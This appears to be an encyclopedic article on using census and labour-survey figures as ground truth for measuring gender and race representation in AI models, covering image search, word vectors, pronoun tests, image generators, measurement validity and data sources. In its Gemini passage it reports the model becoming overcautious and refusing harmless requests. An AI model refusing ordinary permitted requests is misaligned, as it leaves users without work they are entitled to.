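# Using official census statistics as ground truth for evaluating demographic representation in AI models

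## What the comparison is and how it came into use

To judge whether an AI model represents women and men fairly, researchers often compare the people it depicts in a job with official statistics on who does that job. For example, a researcher might ask an image generator for a picture of a surgeon 100 times, count the pictures that show a woman, and compare the result with the share of working surgeons who are women, which is 25.9% in the US figures for 2025. If 8 of the 100 pictures show a woman, the output is 17.9 percentage points below the official figure. If 40 do, it is 14.1 points above.

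The difference is easy to calculate but harder to judge. Someone who wants pictures to mirror the present workforce will object to both results. Someone who wants equal numbers of women and men will also object to both, but far less to the 40. The 25.9% is itself an estimate for one country and one year, based on one agency's rules about who is a surgeon. Machine-learning researchers use the term "ground truth" for the correct answers against which they score a system. How well an official figure fits that term depends on the question the researcher is using it to answer.

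### The official figures and the outputs set beside them

Official statistics are figures that a national statistics office or equivalent government body collects and publishes. Data on jobs come from three kinds of source. A census is a count meant to cover everyone in a country, usually taken every five or ten years. A labour force survey is a regular survey of a sample of households, used to estimate who works and in which jobs. It is more current than a census but subject to sampling error. A register is an administrative list of people or jobs, such as tax or licensing records, that is also used to produce statistics.

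Most of the research uses a survey, the US Current Population Survey, although people often call it "census data". As Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) explain in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, the Census Bureau collects answers from households every month on behalf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and people report their own occupation and gender, with two options for gender. Once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a table with the number of people employed in each detailed occupation and the percentage who are women. For 2025 that percentage, the female share, is 3.1% for carpenters, 62.5% for bakers and 89.6% for receptionists and information clerks.

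The reference figure is the official female share that a researcher picks for comparison. The representation gap is the female share in the model's output minus the reference figure. Amplification occurs when a model shows a mostly male job as even more male than the reference figure, or a mostly female job as even more female.

Every such figure depends on an occupation classification, an official scheme that sorts all jobs into numbered categories. The international scheme is ISCO-08 and the American one is the SOC. How the scheme or the published table groups jobs affects the comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012) gives one figure, 34%, for physicians and surgeons together. A researcher who used it to judge pictures of surgeons would be comparing them with a group that also includes family doctors and paediatricians.

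Model outputs differ in how directly they yield a percentage. For pictures, a person or a classifier program judges whether each figure looks like a woman or a man, and the researcher counts the results. Stories and personas, which are short invented profiles of a person, can be counted the same way using names and pronouns. In a pronoun test, the researcher records which person the system matches "she" to, or which pronoun it supplies. Word associations are the most indirect. They measure how closely a model links "surgeon" with words such as "she" and "he". The resulting score has no natural units, so a researcher can correlate it with official shares across many jobs but cannot subtract one from the other.

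### Image search: official figures as the yardstick

The simplest use of official data is to judge a system's output, as an early study of image search did. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for a range of occupations over four days in July 2013. Three crowd workers labelled each picture for whether it showed women, men, children or people of unknown gender. The researchers then compared the share of women with the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate, which they called their "gold standard".

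The researchers ended up with 45 of the 535 occupations in the official table. They could turn only 96 into search terms, leaving out catch-all categories such as "Miscellaneous media and communication workers" and jobs whose everyday names already indicate a gender, such as tailor and seamstress. They then dropped about half of the 96 because of problems with the images. "Dishwasher" mostly returned machines, "baker" returned people called Baker, pictures of hairdressers included their clients, and many of the firefighters were silhouettes whose gender the labellers could not agree on. A statistical test found no sign that the shares of women in the remaining occupations were distributed differently from those in the full table, though with 45 occupations such a test can miss a moderate difference.

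Women were somewhat less common in the image search results than in the workforce. For an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, the fitted model predicted about 45% women in the search results (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). Kay and colleagues also found weaker evidence (p = 0.06) of what they called stereotype exaggeration, in which an occupation's majority gender is even more dominant in the images than in the workforce. Both effects reduced women's share of the images in male-dominated jobs, but they roughly cancelled out in female-dominated jobs, where the images came close to the official share.

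A further experiment found that search results can shift people's estimates of how many women work in a job, which is a reason to care about the gap. Participants first estimated the share of women in various jobs, and their estimates followed the official figures well (R² of about 0.72). Two weeks later they saw a set of search results whose gender mix the researchers had altered, and estimated again. On average, the pictures they had just seen accounted for about 7% of the second estimate. The shift was small and was measured immediately after exposure, but it followed a single page of results.

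Kay and colleagues then described three ways a designer could choose the mix of women and men. The designer could exaggerate the stereotype, which participants in the study tended to rate as higher quality; correct the results to match reality; or show women and men in equal or nearly equal numbers. The researchers declined to recommend any of the three. The official figure is the target only when the designer chooses to match reality. If the designer chooses balance, the target is the same for every job, and the official figure is useful only for measuring how far the pictures will differ from the workforce.

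### Word vectors: official figures as a check on the measure

Language researchers soon applied the same table to word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that a program calculates for a word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar surroundings receive similar vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) placed occupation words along a line from "he" to "she" and found a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. That comparison used human opinion as its standard and no official data.

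Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, turned to the labour figures instead. They took eight female words, such as "she", "woman" and "sister", and eight male ones, and gave each occupation word *w* a score:

*s(w)* = [average similarity of *w* to the female words − average similarity of *w* to the male words] ÷ standard deviation of its similarity to all sixteen words

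Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A positive score means the occupation word lies closer to the female words. Across 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2015. The paper appeared in *Science* in 2017 under a slightly different title, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, and became a standard reference for the practice.

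Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used the official labour figures in this study to validate their measure, not to show that the vectors were wrong. They wanted to show that ordinary text carries true information about the world along with prejudice, and that their method could recover it. The 0.90 correlation applies only to broad job words, because vectors existed only for single words. The researchers therefore shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped jobs that they could not shorten in this way. The correlation also does not measure scale, so vectors that exaggerated every imbalance in the workforce by the same factor would correlate with the official shares just as well as vectors that reproduced them exactly.

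*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) made a similar comparison using 62 occupations from the UK's Office for National Statistics. It found a correlation of 0.57 between the gender association of the job words and the actual proportion of men and women in the jobs, weaker than the 0.90 in the American study. The two studies covered different countries and used different occupations and gender words, so the difference in correlation cannot be attributed to a single cause.

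Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues extended the comparison back through the twentieth century in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018), using data from the census itself. They used a separate set of word vectors for each decade, built from historical American texts, and compared the gender association of occupation words with women's share of those occupations in the census. The two correlated in every decade from 1910 to 1990. A given score also corresponded to much the same share of women in each decade, with −0.05, for example, corresponding to about 12%. Having checked the scores against the census, they could use them to study subjects that no official statistics cover, such as the adjectives that writers attached to women.

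They ran the same check for ethnic groups, using surnames to represent Hispanic, Asian and White people. The scores predicted the census shares of Hispanic and Asian workers, more clearly for Hispanic workers. They dropped "Smith" because it is both a common surname and a trade.

One result from Garg and colleagues is evidence against treating such vectors as a measure of the workforce. For present-day news text, women's share of an occupation accounted for a little under half of the variation in the scores (r² of 0.46 for the main list). For a smaller list of occupations, they also had crowd workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each job with women or men. When they entered the ratings and the official shares in one regression, the ratings still predicted the vectors' associations, but the official shares no longer added anything detectable (p > 0.2). Because stereotypes resemble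 the official shares, a model that has absorbed the stereotypes will also correlate with the official figures, so a good correlation is weak evidence that the model has learned the actual shares.

### Pronoun tests: official figures as a way to choose and label jobs

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) opened *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* with a riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his injured son reaches hospital, and the surgeon exclaims that the boy is "my son". Many listeners fail to work out that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The researchers used the riddle because computers face the same task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person, which linguists call coreference resolution.

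The Winogender test consists of 720 short sentences about 60 occupations, most of them from the list used in the *Science* study. In one sentence, a paramedic gave a passenger CPR even though "she", "he" or "they" knew it was too late. The pronoun refers to the paramedic in all three versions, so a fair system should give the same answer for "she" as for "he". Across the test, crowd workers agreed with the intended answers 94.9% of the time. The oldest of the three systems studied, which used hand-written rules, changed its answer in 68% of the sentence pairs, compared with 28% for a statistical system and 13% for a neural one.

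Rudinger and colleagues used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to find the direction of the systems' errors. The systems' preference for female pronouns rose with the female share of the occupation, with correlations of 0.55 for the rule-based system and 0.31 for each of the others. The rule-based system's preference had a correlation of 0.87 with a widely used list of gender counts from web text, which suggests that the text is the more direct source of the bias. An imbalance in the workforce can also grow in the text and again in a system's output. Women were 38.5% of managers in the official figures and 5.18% of the mentions of managers in the text counts, and none of the three systems treated any manager as female, which can happen when a system must pick one referent each time.

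In a separate paper with the same main title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) used official figures to build a similar test called WinoBias. They took 40 occupations from the 2017 Current Population Survey and labelled each as male or female according to its majority. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences the pronoun refers to an occupation that its gender dominates, and in the other half to one that the other gender dominates. A system passes if it is equally accurate on both halves. The three systems in the study failed, with an average gap of 21.1 points in F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a system's links that are right with the share of the right links it finds. Retraining on text with the genders swapped, together with other corrections, cut the neural system's gap from 27.2 points to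 2.1 on the harder type of sentence.

WinoBias uses the official shares only to sort jobs into male and female occupations, not to calculate the score. A system that had learned the exact female share of every job and used it to guess would fail. The sorting also discards most of the information in the shares. Salespeople, at 48% women, count as a male occupation just as carpenters do at 2%, and editors, at 52%, count as a female one just as secretaries do at 95%. For jobs near 50%, a small change in the survey figures would flip the label.

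Both teams warned that their tests can reveal bias but cannot prove its absence. *WinoPron* (2024) criticizes Winogender for treating pronouns as a stand-in for social gender, considering only "he" and "she" when it compares systems with the labour statistics, and grouping together different grammatical forms of a pronoun. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that WinoBias uses a fixed list of 40 occupations, each appearing equally often regardless of how many people do the job, and advises caution in applying the results to real uses.

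### From test sentences to generated pictures

Researchers kept using the tests after the systems they were designed for fell out of use. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) gave large language models only the WinoBias sentences in which the pronoun could refer to either occupation, and allowed "don't know" as an answer. Because these sentences have no correct referent, the test measures which answer the model chooses.

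Other researchers used official figures without treating them as the norm. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) followed a small language model through its training and defined bias as any departure from equal association with women and men. By that definition, a model that matched the workforce perfectly would still be biased. The paper used US labour statistics only afterwards, as one outside quantity that might help explain the associations of 54 occupation words.

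Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, also used labels from the 2017 survey, through the WinoBias division of occupations, to test OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3. They asked for pictures of one person, then for pictures of two people, one in a job from the male list and one in a job from the female list. Their score runs from −100, when every figure contradicts the stereotype, to 100, when every figure conforms to it. Jobs on the male list scored −30 when the person appeared alone and 49.74 in the pairs, which means women made up about 65% of the figures in these jobs in the single pictures and about 25% in the paired ones. The first share is rough because there were only three single pictures per job, but the gap is large. For these jobs, whether DALL-E 3 followed the stereotype depended on elicitation, the method a researcher uses to bring out a model's associations.

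Wan and Chang compared the female share in the paired pictures with the official share for each occupation and found that the two broadly rose and fell together. Their ideal, however, was a model equally likely to depict a woman or a man in any job. They also cite an earlier study of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, by Bianchi and colleagues. In that study, every generated flight attendant looked like a woman, while labour statistics show that women are a majority of flight attendants but not all of them. This is an extreme case of amplification, which can be detected only by comparing a model's output with an outside figure.

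### The choices, in order

Anyone who repeats the surgeon comparison has to make a series of choices, and the earlier ones limit the later:

1. Decide what the official figure is meant to show, and whether the pictures ought to match it or some other mix.
2. Choose the source and the year, and check whom the source counts as working.
3. Match the gender that people report in a survey to the gender that a viewer perceives in a picture, and do the same for race if the study covers it.
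4. Read the published percentage together with its margin of error, and find out what the table leaves blank.
5. Find the official category that corresponds to the word in the prompt. "Surgeon" may have a row of its own; for "CEO", Ju and colleagues had to substitute "Chief Executives".
6. Settle which country's figures apply when the prompt names no country.
7. Calculate the gap, over a stated number of outputs, prompts and occupations.
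8. Judge whether the gap shows a fault in the model.

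## Decide what the official figure is meant to show

A researcher who finds a woman in 8 of 100 generated pictures of surgeons, when women are 25.9% of American surgeons, could draw three different conclusions. The pictures are inaccurate about who does the job today. The generator exaggerates an imbalance that already exists. Or the pictures fall short of an ideal, such as equal numbers of women and men. The same set of pictures can do well on one of these counts and badly on another:

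| Women in 100 pictures of surgeons | Gap from the official 25.9% | Amplification | Distance from equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −17.9 points | yes | 42 points |
| 26 | +0.1 points | no | 24 points |
| 40 | +14.1 points | no | 10 points |
| 50 | +24.1 points | no | 0 points |

Only accuracy and amplification depend on the official figure. Judging whether 8 women in 100 exaggerates men's majority among surgeons requires knowing how large that majority is, but a target of equal numbers requires no workforce data.

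One exception is the ideal that every job should mirror the whole population, a target that does come from official statistics. This exception matters more for race than for gender, because a population's racial shares can be far from equal. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a program that rewrites prompts so that an image generator produces a chosen mix of people. When the program finds no reliable statistics for a prompt, it defaults to about 16.7% for each of six skin types, a split that few if any national populations would match.

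A claim of amplification also has to specify what the model amplifies. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on image generators, defines amplification relative to the training data. It cites a study in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women were 25% of the engineers in the training set. This comparison isolates what the model added, whereas a comparison with official statistics also includes any imbalance already present in the training photographs.

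People who require a model's output to match the workforce as it is apply a descriptive standard, while those who require it to match a distribution they consider desirable apply a normative one. Smith and colleagues found both in use. As a descriptive example, they cite Naik and Nushi, who reported in 2023 that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the US workforce figures. Smith and colleagues also complain that researchers commonly name a target without saying how close the output must come to it. Without that threshold, researchers can report a model's distance from the target but have no basis for saying that it passed or failed.

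### Touileb and colleagues' two scores

Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) make the descriptive case most plainly in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*. They observe that most research on gender and occupations treats equality as the goal, and propose that national census data can offer "a reliable ground truth" for a second, descriptive assessment. They keep the normative assessment and calculate a score for each.

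They took lists of occupations, with the percentages of women and men in each, from the statistics agencies of four countries: 235 for France, 2,415 for Norway, 3,325 for the United Kingdom and 314 for the United States. These are not all census figures either, since the American ones come from the Current Population Survey.

The ten models in the study are of an older type, trained to fill in blanked-out words. So Touileb and colleagues wrote sentences such as "She works as a carpenter" and "The brothers wanted to work as carpenters", and blanked out the word for the person. For each language they used 28 such words, about half of them female, with several verb phrases in the past, present and future. This gave 12,726 sentences for France, 69,720 for Norway, 50,700 for the UK and 48,984 for the US. They recorded the probability each model gave to each gendered word in the blank, and averaged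 the results to get a female and a male percentage for every occupation.

They then sorted the occupations into three classes. An occupation is female-dominated if more than 55% of its workers are women, male-dominated if more than 55% are men, and balanced if each gender makes up 45–55%. The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations that the model places in the same class as the official data. The normative score is the percentage that the model places in the balanced class, regardless of the official data.

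Normative scores ranged from 0 to 18.55, and descriptive scores from 34.10 to 48.88. Touileb and colleagues concluded that all the models did poorly by the normative standard, while most had an "adequate" descriptive score. They also broke the descriptive score down by class. The table shows some of the results, and its last three columns add up to the descriptive score, apart from rounding.

| Model and country | Normative score | Descriptive score | From female-dominated jobs | From male-dominated jobs | From balanced jobs |
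|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large, US | 12.46 | 48.88 | 40.09 | 7.02 | 1.75 |
| BERT base, US | 17.25 | 43.29 | 39.93 | 0.95 | 2.39 |
| RoBERTa large, US | 0.31 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa base, US | 0.15 | 42.81 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa large, UK | 0.00 | 34.56 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NB-BERT large, Norway | 11.35 | 40.90 | 33.82 | 6.95 | 0.12 |
| NorBERT2, Norway | 3.17 | 34.67 | 33.57 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
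| BARThez, France | 6.45 | 37.08 | 0.00 | 37.08 | 0.00 |
| CamemBERT, France | 10.46 | 34.10 | 0.00 | 34.10 | 0.00 |

The breakdown casts doubt on the word "adequate". RoBERTa's 42.81 on the American data comes entirely from female-dominated occupations. The model placed no male-dominated occupations in the right class and put almost nothing in the balanced band, so it must have favoured women for nearly all the male-dominated jobs, including crane operators. Both sizes of RoBERTa have exactly the same score, and no other model matched more of the female-dominated jobs, so 42.81% is probably the proportion of female-dominated occupations on the American list. If so, a program that always answered "female" without reading the sentence would get the same score.

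The other results look weaker against that baseline. On the American data, BERT base beats the constant answer by half a point and BERT large by about six points. The French models have the opposite pattern, with all of their matches coming from male-dominated jobs. Reporting accuracy within each class would have made the problem obvious, because a program that always answers "female" gets 100% of the female-dominated jobs right and none of the others, for an average of 33.3% over the three classes.

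The bands also make the descriptive score too coarse to detect amplification within a band, even though detecting amplification is one of the main reasons to consult official data. If women are 56% of the workers in an occupation and the model puts them at 99%, the occupation counts as a match.

Keeping the two scores separate was still a sound decision, because a combined score would hide the conflict between them. A model that matched the workforce perfectly would get a normative score no higher than the share of jobs that are balanced.

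### The thing measured and the concept claimed

Even if someone repaired the score and the official figures were perfect, it would still be unclear whether a model that matched them was fair. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give computer scientists a vocabulary from the social sciences for this problem. A construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. An operationalization is the measurable thing a researcher uses in its place, such as income. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to algorithms come from a mismatch between the two.

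In one of their examples, American hospitals and insurers used a model to find the patients who most needed extra care, and the model used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients had different costs from white patients with the same needs, because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. The billing records could have been accurate, but they measured spending, and the model's users treated them as a measure of need.

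An official female share can go wrong in the same way. It measures who is employed in a job, and it can do so very well. But a researcher who uses it as the correct answer for fair representation also has to assume that fair output mirrors the workforce, and a better survey cannot justify that assumption. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. They argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are about values, and that the mathematics makes it harder for the people affected by the systems to take part. They also object to treating measurements as a "source of ground truth", as though they were direct and free of error.

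Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same theory to generative AI and separate four levels. For the surgeon comparison they might look like this:

- **Background concept:** fair representation of women and men, in all the senses that people give it.
- **Systematized concept:** an explicit definition, for example that the share of generated surgeons who look like women should be within five points of women's share of employed surgeons in the United States.
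- **Measurement instruments:** the prompts, the people or program labelling the pictures, and the official table.
- **Measurements:** 8 women in 100 pictures, and a gap of −17.9 points.

Whether the definition captures fairness is a conceptual debate, and a philosopher, a surgeon or a user of the generator can take part in it. Whether the labellers read the pictures correctly, or the table covers the right workers, is an operational debate. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument without stating a definition. They cite two well-known tests of stereotyping whose crowd workers had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, including whether a true generalization about a group counts as one. "Most receptionists are women" is a generalization of that kind. Wallach and colleagues also warn that wide use of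 a set of labels does not validate it, and this applies equally to the Bureau of Labor Statistics table.

The theory also includes practical checks, such as face validity (whether results look plausible) and convergent validity (whether they agree with other, well-tested measures of the same thing). RoBERTa's bias toward female crane operators looks doubtful, and it fits poorly with the many studies in which English-language systems associate male-dominated jobs with men. The test sentences or the averaging may have produced this result, rather than what the model learned about crane operators.

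### Should output mirror the workforce?

Any target is open to scrutiny once somebody states it. One attraction of the descriptive standard is that its figures are public, so two people who disagree about a generator's pictures of carpenters can both look up the table and agree that women are 3.1% of carpenters, but a target of 50% is just as public and even easier to check. Nizam and Davis designed their program so that the user declares a target, which may be equal shares, official statistics or a mix of the user's own, and the program records it with its sources. Nizam and Davis take no position on which target is correct. In their tests, the official figures were harder to audit than equal shares because the statistics came in racial categories while the researchers measured skin tone. They could calculate how far the pictures were from an equal split of skin tones, but for the official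 targets they could report only whether skin tones had shifted in the expected direction.

With official figures, developers also don't have to invent proportions. A developer who doesn't match the workforce has to decide, for instance, whether half of all midwives should be men. Prompting for diversity can also overshoot. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral prompts with prompts that encouraged diversity, using five image generators and five roles, such as nurse and chief executive. It found that some generators diversify well, some barely respond, and others "overcorrect into unrealistic uniformity".

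This advantage is limited to prompts that official statistics cover. No agency publishes the demographic make-up of "a smiling person", one of Nizam and Davis's examples, so their program defaults to equal shares for such prompts. Where figures do exist, a developer who follows them makes fewer arbitrary choices but still has to choose the country and the year.

A more serious argument is that equal output could hide real inequality. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model that ignored all differences between groups could pass 32 of them. The paper then introduced questions whose correct answers depend on real differences between groups. One set used Bureau of Labor Statistics data for 2017 to 2020 as the answer key and asked, for example, which of two racial groups was overrepresented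 among social and human service assistants. Models often got worse at such questions when told to be unbiased. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither women nor men were.

That is a good reason to apply the descriptive standard to questions of fact. It applies less clearly to pictures, because someone who types "a nurse" has not asked how many nurses are women. A model could correctly state the share of nurses who are women and still draw equal numbers of women and men.

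The main objection to the descriptive standard is that a user who asks for one nurse is not asking for a random draw from all nurses. A single picture also cannot be judged right or wrong against a percentage. The user may want a character for a story, a picture that readers will recognize at a glance, or a nurse who looks like the staff of a particular clinic.

Treating each picture as a guess about a real worker does not rescue the standard either. Women are 62.5% of American bakers. If a model draws women 62.5% of the time, and we compare each picture with a baker chosen at random, the genders agree with probability

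0.625² + 0.375² ≈ 0.53.

If the model draws a woman every time, the gender it shows matches that of a randomly chosen worker with probability 0.625. No other policy is right more often for individual pictures, yet this one never shows a man in the job. A model can match the workforce only across a large collection of pictures, so the case for matching has to be made for the collection as a whole.

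Defenders of using the official share can reply that a company does produce a large collection. Across millions of requests for a nurse, its generator will show women some percentage of the time, whether or not anyone chose that percentage, and there is at least a reason for choosing the official share. A company therefore cannot avoid having a default mix, but this doesn't establish that the default should be the official share.

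Wang and colleagues call a test descriptive if it asks about facts, normative if it asks for a value judgement, and "correlation" if its prompts leave open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the 37 tests they reviewed were correlation tests. One of these compared the jobs that a model gave to women and men with the rates in society, so using official data does not by itself turn an open prompt into a question of fact. For open prompts, Wang and colleagues suggest letting the user choose, where possible. Their example is Google Translate, which translates the Turkish *o bir doktor*, whose pronoun has no gender, as both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

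Critics also say that matching the workforce makes its inequalities look natural. If nearly every carpenter in a child's picture book, school worksheet and search results is a man, the child may conclude that carpentry is for men. Jacobs and Wallach treat such effects as part of a measurement's validity, and want researchers to ask what kind of world its use will help to create. There is some evidence that images can change people's beliefs about real groups, including two studies cited by Smith and colleagues. In one of them, the image-search experiment, altered results slightly shifted estimates of women's share of a job.

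The same experiment can support the other side. If pictures shift people's estimates, showing equal numbers of female and male carpenters would make those estimates less accurate, and a viewer who thinks half of carpenters are women may see no problem to solve. The experiment measured beliefs about the workforce, not later career choices, so it cannot show which effect matters more. But if a generator amplifies the workforce's gender imbalance, both sides would first correct it in the same direction. Going from 8 women in 100 pictures of surgeons to 26 would bring the pictures closer to both the workforce and equality.

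### Which standard suits which use

The descriptive standard fits best when the output stands in for a population. Some researchers and companies have language models answer questionnaires as thousands of invented people because this is cheaper than a survey. If half of the invented carpenters are women, the results will give far too much weight to the views of female carpenters, and the share should be corrected to the official 3.1%. Polling firms adjust their real samples to official totals for the same reason. Here the official figure is close to ground truth, although the invented women's answers may not resemble those of real women even when the number of women is right. The match also has to hold for combinations of characteristics, such as age and region among female carpenters, which a single percentage doesn't show.

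The case for matching the official figure is weaker for stock images. A buyer usually wants one picture to illustrate an article or an advertisement, and nobody will read that picture as an estimate of who works in a profession. But the seller controls a whole page of results, and can match the workforce, show equal numbers of each group or let the buyer choose, and should say which. The official figure is still a useful check. If women are a quarter of a profession but 8% of the pictures on offer, the catalogue underrepresents them, and even someone who rejects the descriptive standard has reason to object.

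The normative standard suits children's stories better. Wang and colleagues give creative storytelling as an example of a task that leaves the aim open. A story about a carpenter has one carpenter in it, and parents and teachers often choose stories partly to widen a child's idea of what people can do. A publisher could want half of its fictional carpenters to be women without making any claim about the real workforce. The normative standard would not suit a children's reference book on how many people work in each trade, because that book makes factual claims.

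Accuracy matters again for historical scenes, but there is usually no official figure to check them against. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced images that included racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan also reported that the model had become overcautious and refused some harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the offensive and biased responses were "completely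 unacceptable", according to a note reviewed by NPR (Michigan Public, 2024).

Google's error was to apply one standard to every request. Showing a range of people is a reasonable default when a prompt asks for dog walkers without saying who they are, but it misrepresents the German army in 1943. A rule that always matched present-day official statistics would have failed too, because the makeup of today's workforce is no guide to who took part in a past event.

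The episode also entered American politics. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) states that "one major AI model", which it does not name, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, summarizes the order as telling federal agencies to buy language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The truth-seeking principle settles how a model should depict the Founding Fathers, but not how it should depict "a nurse", because that prompt makes no claim that could be true or false.

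Researchers measuring historical accuracy had to find their reference data elsewhere. For *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) compiled 756 records of the race or gender of participants in historical events, which a language model extracted from Wikipedia. Two human annotators checked a sample and judged about 93% of the labels correct. Adding a request for diversity to the prompt reduced the accuracy of the pictures by 11.03% on average. For DALL-E 3, accuracy about which racial groups were present fell from 64.90% to 56.63% with one such request, but rose to 68.55% when the prompt also included relevant facts from Wikipedia. Giving a generator information about the event can therefore reduce the loss of accuracy when a prompt asks for diversity.

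Images of everyday life in the past are harder to check than images of famous events. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images from prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century". The prompts named no country, and the researchers judged that they could not establish a factual baseline for so many activities, places and periods, so they asked the language model GPT-4o for plausible demographic percentages. Where they could compare its estimates with historical data, in education, agriculture and work, the average error was 4.64 percentage points, but they checked only gender and continent, not race. They present the estimates as a rough reference point, not as a standard for how the past should look. A gap between the images and this baseline may come from an error by the image generator or by GPT-4o.

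Official statistics are more useful for jobs in the recent past. Researchers have compared word vectors for 1910 to 1990 with US census figures, which give women's share of many occupations in each decade. A set of pictures of "an American bookkeeper in 1950" could therefore, in principle, have a reference figure.

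## Choose the source and check whom it counts as working

None of the figures that Touileb and colleagues use for four countries come directly from a census, although their paper's title includes "census data". The American and British figures come from surveys. The British one is the Annual Population Survey, which the Office for National Statistics runs with a sample of households. For France they used occupational profiles from the labour ministry, and for Norway a page on gender equality from utdanning.no, a public careers website.

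The paper lists 415 occupations for Norway and 325 for the UK. These totals are easy to misread as 2,415 and 3,325 because a footnote number stands directly in front of each. Only the smaller totals divide evenly into the number of test sentences, giving 168 sentences per occupation for Norway (69,720 in total) and 156 for the UK (50,700 in total).

The United States census no longer covers occupations, so researchers cannot use it for current figures. According to the Census Bureau's *About Occupation*, the census long form collected occupation data until 2000, and the American Community Survey has since replaced it. Even the long form went to only about one household in six.

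### The main sources compared

The two American household surveys have opposite strengths. The Current Population Survey samples 60,000 eligible households a month. That number is the same as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2026 *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey*. One respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago, partly because fewer households take part. An occupation with 70,000 workers would therefore have about 20 respondents in a typical month. Interviewers also survey the same address for four months, stop for eight and return for four more, so a yearly average contains far fewer than twelve separate samples.

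The American Community Survey is much larger than the Current Population Survey. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the 2024 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2025) gives the survey's yearly sample as about 3.5 million addresses and 150,000 residents of group quarters, such as dormitories and nursing homes. The law requires people to answer the American Community Survey, while the Current Population Survey is voluntary.

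The Current Population Survey is smaller than the American Community Survey but measures who is working more carefully. According to a Census Bureau comparison, it has 16 questions on employment status, including some on self-employment and unpaid family work, and its interviewers are trained in what the terms mean. The American Community Survey has seven, and many households fill in the form themselves. The two surveys still give broadly similar occupation figures. The Census Bureau's *Comparison on Industry, Occupation, Class of Worker*, which used data for 2003, found no difference in the relative sizes of four of six broad occupation groups. The American Community Survey had a smaller share of workers in management and professional jobs and a larger share in sales and office jobs. The comparison did not cover the share of women in each group, so surveys that agree on the size of a group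 could still disagree on how many of its workers are women.

In the American Community Survey, people describe their main occupation and duties in their own words, and Census Bureau staff and software sort the answers into 569 categories. When an answer is missing, the bureau copies the occupation of someone with similar characteristics, such as age, education, income and sex. Matching on sex keeps the copied answers from pulling every occupation towards the gender mix of the whole workforce. But it also means that a female carpenter who leaves the question blank will probably be recorded in an occupation more typical of women. The copied answers repeat the gender pattern in the answers people gave, so they add no new evidence about it.

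Researchers can't check either survey's female shares against a full count. The Census Bureau weights the American Community Survey so that the numbers of women and men match its population estimates, but it has no separate count of female carpenters to match. The bureau recommends comparing percentages instead of totals where possible, which suits a researcher who needs only the female share. Totals can shift for reasons that have little to do with jobs. For example, the civilian labour force grew by nearly 4 million in the 2024 figures, partly because the bureau had improved its method for estimating migration.

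The larger survey also offers local figures, but its standard tables merge many occupations. The 2024 table for Alaska, reproduced in the Arctic statistics database ArcticStat, combines physicians and surgeons in one row, as the other survey's national table for 2011 did. That row has an estimated 1,074 women, give or take 713. A researcher who wants the 569 separate categories usually has to use the anonymized individual records.

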